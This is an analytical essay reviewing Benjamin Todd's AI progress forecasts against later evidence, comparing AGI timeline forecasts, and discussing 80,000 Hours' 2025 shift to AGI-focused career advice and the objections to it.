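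Revenue was the one area where Todd thought he might have been too optimistic. His median forecast for the leading AI companies was $225 billion a year by the end of 2026. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together, and by his count the two had passed $100 billion by July. In October, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections.

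The correction might lower Todd's July total, if that total relied on the higher figure for OpenAI. The superforecasters' forecast would probably still be too low, because subtracting the full $20 billion leaves $80 billion in July, with five months of growth to come before their deadline. A lower total would also make Todd's own forecast of $225 billion look less accurate.

Todd counted three forecasts within his ranges and two that were much too low. The maths problem is a third miss. The successes were provisional in October because the deadlines for the revenue and time horizon forecasts had not yet passed.

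### Adding and doubling

Todd gave two reasons why his forecasts of AI progress were too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had not known whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread low benchmark scores. He wrote that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big an improvement as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like one from 10% to 12%.

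Suppose a model scores 2% and its successor 4%. For each new model, one forecaster adds two points, another doubles the score, and a third doubles the ratio of solved to unsolved problems.

| New models | Add two points | Double the score | Double the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 8% | 16% | 14% |
| 4 | 10% | 32% | 25% |
| 5 | 12% | 64% | 40% |
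| 6 | 14% | 128% | 57% |

All three forecasters agree at the start, but after five models the first is far behind. The score can't keep doubling, though, because no model can solve more than 100% of the problems. Doubling the odds avoids this because each step removes only a share of the remaining problems.

This mistake explains only part of the FrontierMath miss. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the best score rises from 24% after o3 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, about one doubling of the odds in a year. The odds then doubled four or five times in about nine months to reach 94%. A forecaster who used the right curve at the 2025 pace would have predicted about 58% for the end of 2026. "Almost everyone" is also too strong for 2025 alone, because the median forecaster in Epoch AI's survey predicted 40% on FrontierMath, almost exactly right, though the same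 group was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

### From benchmarks to real work

Todd's article gave what he considered the best argument against his view. AI might become superhuman at clearly defined tasks but stay poor at long, messy ones, which are hard to train for because nobody can quickly check the answers. Most knowledge work includes many of these messy tasks. If coding is half of a software engineer's job, doing it ten times faster only about doubles the engineer's output. Todd replied that time horizons were getting longer, and that people can usually break long tasks into short ones.

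Benchmark scores have risen since then, as Todd said they would if scaling continued, which supports his claim about the trends. They support a date for AGI less directly, because the date also depends on how well the scores carry over to ordinary work and what level of ability is enough. The maths results do not settle the date either, because even in the slower scenario Todd expected AI to speed up a few fields, such as mathematics, where answers can be checked.

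The strongest recent evidence for the sceptical side comes from the AI companies' own data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google had released about their own work. For the same models at 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's estimate for the best models in September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which was therefore about 12 minutes. He linked to one of Todd's extrapolations as an example of the problem.

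Critics told Naam that he might have used the wrong benchmark index, that Anthropic might be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the tasks might be impossible. The last point could matter a lot, since no system can succeed 80% of the time if a quarter of the tasks are impossible. Still, such errors would have to be very large to close a 33-fold gap. A study that AI Forecast Ledger listed in October is another sign of the same problem. Coding agents produced more code, but developers did not finish more software because human review became the bottleneck.

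The philosopher Toby Ord doubts a later step in the argument. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a 2026 podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, he argued that automating coding and experiments would not be enough to set off an explosion in AI progress, because AI research also depends on breakthroughs and on decisions about what to pursue.

The main evidence against Ord is a METR assessment of Anthropic, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues discussed in November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress 1.7 times, which they noted is a bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times more productive. In a 2025 footnote, Todd had called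 a doubling of researchers' productivity a key point because it might be enough to start a feedback loop. If METR is right, at least one company may already have reached that point.

That would confirm an important part of Todd's forecast well before 2030, but it would not refute Ord, since people at Anthropic may still be supplying the breakthroughs while AI does the rest faster. Outsiders also cannot fully check the estimate. According to Naam, Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence.

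### Other forecasters' dates

The AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute both published prominent forecasts in 2026. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel that Todd joined. The two groups' milestones differ from Todd's and from each other's.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
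|---|---|---|
| Todd, spring 2025 | AI that contributes meaningfully to AI research | Roughly 50% by around 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder: the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Three authors' medians: November 2027, January 2029, January 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI | Likely in 2027 |
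| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, polled April and May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | If this century, median expert 2050 and median superforecaster 2047 |

The August medians come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. The panel's dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

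Different definitions explain some of the spread, since an Automated Coder only has to write software and so should arrive before AI that can do every office job. But definitions do not explain the biggest gap. The AI Futures Project's most demanding milestone is at least as hard as the Forecasting Research Institute's, yet the project's forecasters think theirs could easily arrive before 2028, about two decades before the panel's medians. The panel answered months before the METR assessment, which was the biggest reason for the November update. The rest of the gap is probably a disagreement about how quickly automated AI research would lead to automating everything else.

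Neither group has earned complete trust. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have mostly predicted slower progress on benchmarks than occurred. The AI Futures Project has done better so far. In February, its first assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), put progress at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. By August, the group's estimate was 70–90%. But its forecast dates change quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 at the start of the year to mid-2028 by April. By August, it was November 2027. Even the most aggressive version of the group's August model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up the group inferred from METR's report in November.

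## From AGI timelines to career choices and a new strategy for 80,000 Hours

In March 2025 Todd argued that people could choose jobs now even if forecasters kept disagreeing for years about when AGI would arrive. He was writing a new careers guide, which he summarised in an 80,000 Hours primer, *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do*. He thought the chance of AGI setting off an explosion in technology before 2030, meaning something like a century of progress in under ten years, was "high enough to act on".

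### The argument of the primer

Todd applied the usual 80,000 Hours tests of scale, neglectedness and tractability, and added a deadline. He ranked loss of control over AI as the most serious problem, followed by concentration of power and new bioweapons. He estimated that only a few thousand people worked full time on the risks, compared with millions on issues like international development and climate change. Hundreds of jobs could help, and most were not technical.

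Tractability is the weakest part of this argument. 80,000 Hours had more than 500,000 newsletter subscribers, so a few hundred jobs could employ only a tiny share of them. Todd also admitted it was extremely hard to know whether a given action made things better or worse. If so, a shortage of people does not by itself show that one more person would help.

Todd thought people over about 25 should usually spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and meeting people in the field, then apply for jobs. Someone just starting out might get a fellowship straight away, but would more often need one to three years to build a skill such as policy work, information security or running organisations. He still listed earning to give as an option and did not think everyone should work on AI.

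On 29 April he published *Should you quit your job – and work on risks from AI?* on his Substack. He had already partly answered this question in the primer, where he wrote that people on the fence could try working on AI for five years, because AI would be important even without AGI and they could probably return to their old path. This is a good argument for a software engineer, who would come back with useful skills, but it is weaker for someone who would have to leave medical training or an academic post that they might not get back.

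### Three scenarios

Todd's 2026 book, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, is mostly about general methods for choosing a career, and he described his own views on causes as a small part of it. He was more explicit about timing in interviews about the book, telling The Cognitive Revolution that he planned for three scenarios.

In the short scenario, AI companies automate AI research within one to four years, and AI that can do almost any job on a computer follows by about 2029. In the medium scenario, bottlenecks delay automated research until the early 2030s. Progress might then depend on building many more chips, so very powerful AI might not arrive until the end of the 2030s. In the plateau scenario, scaling becomes too expensive and progress slows for decades. Todd thought a plateau was increasingly unlikely but still wanted people to plan for it.

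In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd gave an argument against everyone acting as if the short scenario were true. Some people favor that approach because the world would be least prepared for the short scenario and extra help would matter most. But if AGI arrives in 2029, a student who has just started college might not have graduated by then. Someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be 10 or 100 times more able to help than a new graduate. The student may therefore do more good by preparing for the medium scenario, even at the risk of being too late.

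Todd suggested that people aim for the year when their rising ability to help crosses the falling value of extra help. But the crossing point depends on the units used, so the best year is the one when the two multiplied together are highest. It is still sensible to conclude, as he did, that most young people should aim for a date somewhat later than the short scenario.

The numbers in the following example are illustrative, not Todd's. A new graduate and a senior official can each start helping now or train for two years first. Training doubles the graduate's yearly output but raises the official's by only 20%, and neither contributes while training. A year of work counts double in the short scenario, when few people are helping, and half in a plateau. The last three columns show results in years of each person's current work.

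| Scenario | Chance | Years left to help | Value of a year | Either acts now | Graduate trains | Official trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40% | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Medium | 40% | 8 | 1 | 8 | 12 | 7.2 |
| Plateau | 20% | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 18 | 10.8 |
| Expected value | | | | 7.6 | 10.0 | 6.0 |

The graduate should train and the official should start now. The graduate's result is fairly robust. If the medium scenario stays twice as likely as the plateau, the short scenario would need a probability above about 73% to reverse it. Valuing a year in the short scenario at more than eight, instead of two, would also reverse it, so the result depends heavily on how neglected that scenario is. In practice, training and starting work often overlap, because Todd thought a job in the field was often the best training for it.

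Shorter training can be worthwhile even in a short career. Todd expected good opportunities to continue for one to ten years after AGI, so he wanted people to look beyond its arrival. He wrote in the primer that a year spent becoming 30% more productive was probably worth it. Over five years, that gives 5.2 years' worth of work instead of five. He later told The Cognitive Revolution that a 20% gain would also make a year of training worthwhile within five years. This is slightly too optimistic if the person does nothing useful during the training year, since they would then do only 4.8 years' worth of work and break even after six years.

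### Jobs, donations and automation

By 2026 Todd was recommending a wider range of work than technical research. He told 80,000 Hours that organisations tackling AI's risks were short of operations staff, such as managers and accountants, and also needed people in communications and policy. He thought people could move into such roles within months, but warned that many were very competitive. Those who could not change jobs could donate, correct misconceptions or build political support for a temporary pause in AI development. He noticed that many people who considered AI the most pressing problem still gave to malaria charities, and thought this rarely made sense.

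Qureshi, who interviewed Todd for the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked whether AI would soon take the jobs he was recommending. Todd replied that partial automation often makes the remaining human work more valuable. Engineers who direct AI agents, for example, were busier than before because somebody had to review all the code. He thought people should follow the most valuable work as it changes rather than look for a permanently safe job. In his view, a student who could become a consultant should not train as a plumber, because the pay gap was still large and might take a long time to close.

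### The strategy of March 2025

On 20 March 2025, two days before Todd posted his summary of the primer, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people work on a safe transition to AGI. It said that it now expected AGI sooner and that people could still influence AGI before laws and norms were in place. It also had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well alongside everything else.

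Bowerman said in the comments that 80,000 Hours mainly used a Google DeepMind definition of AGI, which requires a system to perform as well as at least half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. This standard is easier to meet than being able to do almost any job on a computer. He agreed with a critic that the Metaculus forecast cited in the announcement was a mediocre substitute, partly because it left out long-term planning.

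80,000 Hours stopped writing new articles on topics unrelated to AGI and planned little or no research into other careers. It also gave less attention to building the effective altruism community. Its old articles stayed online, and it still counted work on subjects like biosecurity as relevant where AI increased the risk. In April Bowerman expected the share of podcast episodes about AI to rise from about 40% to 80%. The job board would still list other roles, but fewer. Advising would not change much, because advisers already favoured people interested in AI, though other applicants would face a higher bar. The headhunting service would continue to concentrate on AI.

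The forum announcement describes AGI "by 2030" as plausible, while the current website version, 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, has "within the next decade". Both originally had "by 2030", and 80,000 Hours kept that wording on its website through January 2026. It explained in a footnote that it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and that neither period had more than a 50% chance.

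There is still a case for the strategy under the new wording, because it only required AGI by 2030 to be plausible. But the new wording makes Todd's medium scenario more important, which strengthens the case for training first.

### Objections and replies

The main complaint was that effective altruism would lose its best-known adviser on many causes. A commenter called Rockwell found the new direction valuable, but wrote under the 80,000 Hours announcement that newer groups could not quickly replace 13 years of trust and expertise. Cody Fenwick, a staff member, answered that the old advice would remain useful to people who were sceptical about AI, and that AI had been the top priority for years. He was right, but old articles become less useful as jobs and evidence change. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the community, did not think it was the right place to host a replacement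 for now. Its head hoped that Probably Good, another careers charity, would take on much of the work.

Others worried that fewer people would discover effective altruism. Noah Birnbaum, who ran a student group at the University of Chicago, expected the group to stop sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for advice. Romain Barbe wrote that he would have skipped a website about AI careers when he first looked for advice, yet he later gave the largest part of his donations to AI. Chana Messinger of 80,000 Hours conceded that the change was "definitely a hit" to recruitment but thought it was worth it. In reply to a similar complaint, Bowerman said the organisation's purpose was to solve the world's most pressing problems, "not to get people into EA".

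This dispute is partly about numbers. Arden Koehler, who ran the website, accepted that the audience might shrink but argued that 80,000 Hours could still do more good, because some careers have far more impact than others. If careers in AI do ten times as much good as the alternatives, 80,000 Hours could lose many readers and still increase its impact. But Barbe's story suggests that some of the lost readers would have ended up supporting AI work too.

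Several people suggested a separate brand for AI careers, which would keep the old name for general advice and protect it if AI progress stalled. Koehler said the team had considered a second website, jokingly named "10,000 Hours?", but building it would take time and the change felt urgent. She admitted that a slowdown in AI might damage the organisation's reputation, but thought the organisation should be honest about its views. Neel Nanda, another commenter, also preferred openness to merely appearing neutral. Honesty is a good reason to state the AI focus clearly, though 80,000 Hours could also have done so with a separate brand.

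Some people also complained about how 80,000 Hours made the decision. Ben Plaut, an AI safety researcher, thought it odd that the staff alone had decided something that would affect the whole community, and another commenter wanted more notice. Messinger had said that 80,000 Hours had been discussing the change for more than a year, and Fenwick had said that it published the strategy partly so that others could assess it and coordinate. These statements show that the decision was not hasty, but not that anyone consulted the community beforehand.

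80,000 Hours set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course and promised to identify signs that the strategy was failing, such as new information about AI's likely path. One commenter asked when it would do this and whether it would publish the signs. Another proposed that it commit to returning to the broader approach if AI investment or benchmark scores fell short of a stated level by 2030. No staff member had answered either comment by early April. The later change from 2030 to "the next decade" shows why a fixed condition would help, because without one an organisation can keep moving its expected date and never have to reconsider its strategy.

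### Results and separation from Effective Ventures

In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reported that its staff grew by 53% between 2022 and 2024, while the time people spent with its content grew by 30%. A reader calculated that the cost per hour of engagement had risen from about $15 to $18. These figures cover the years before the new strategy. By mid-2025, engagement was already more than double the total for all of 2024, mostly because of a new video programme.

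This suggests that the focus on AI did not prevent 80,000 Hours from reaching a large audience. But hours of video watched don't measure career changes, and the growth may be due more to the format than to the subject. In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, 80,000 Hours again did well as an influence on people getting involved, but the survey came too early to measure any loss of recruits. Since late 2025 the organisation has published shorter updates in place of its in-depth reviews.

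80,000 Hours also left its parent organisation, Effective Ventures, on 1 April 2025, less than two weeks after announcing the strategy. It had already announced the separation in December 2023, 15 months before the strategy. It expected to gain legal, financial and reputational independence. It set up a charity and a separate non-profit company, because some of its work, such as advising people about jobs at for-profit companies, might not count as charitable under UK rules.

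When 80,000 Hours announced its new boards, it mentioned its sharper focus on AI but said the separation would not significantly affect its core work. It did not give the new focus as a reason for the separation. Several new board members came from organisations that work on AI or forecasting, including the UK government's AI institute and the Forecasting Research Institute.

### Todd's part in the decision

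No published document shows that Todd proposed, wrote or approved the strategy. 80,000 Hours and Bowerman made the announcement, which Bowerman said was based on a longer strategy document to which he had added footnotes. Seven staff members replied to comments in the first two weeks, but Todd did not. He was not on either of the new boards.

The best evidence of Todd's involvement is that he was writing a guide that would help make the public case for the strategy. 80,000 Hours did not try to fully defend its claim about AGI by 2030 in the announcement, and promised to say more in this upcoming AGI careers guide. Todd's job as president had also included advising on strategy since 2022, so he could have influenced the decision, but nobody has described what he advised or whether it changed anyone's mind.

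Messinger said the discussions had lasted for more than a year, which means they began in early 2024 or before. Todd began his series of Substack posts about AI in December 2024, so the posts cannot have started the discussions, although he may have made the same points in private.

Todd gave a similar reason for his own change of work, telling 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that shorter timelines had strengthened the case for working directly on AI compared with building effective altruism, which was more indirect. The organisation's public wording also fits his advice after FTX about keeping some distance from the brand. On the forum it said "EA values" were still important, while on its website it referred to its own "core values", informed by effective altruism. But when a commenter asked about its public association with effective altruism, Jess Binksmith of 80,000 Hours said the organisation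 planned to keep its existing approach.
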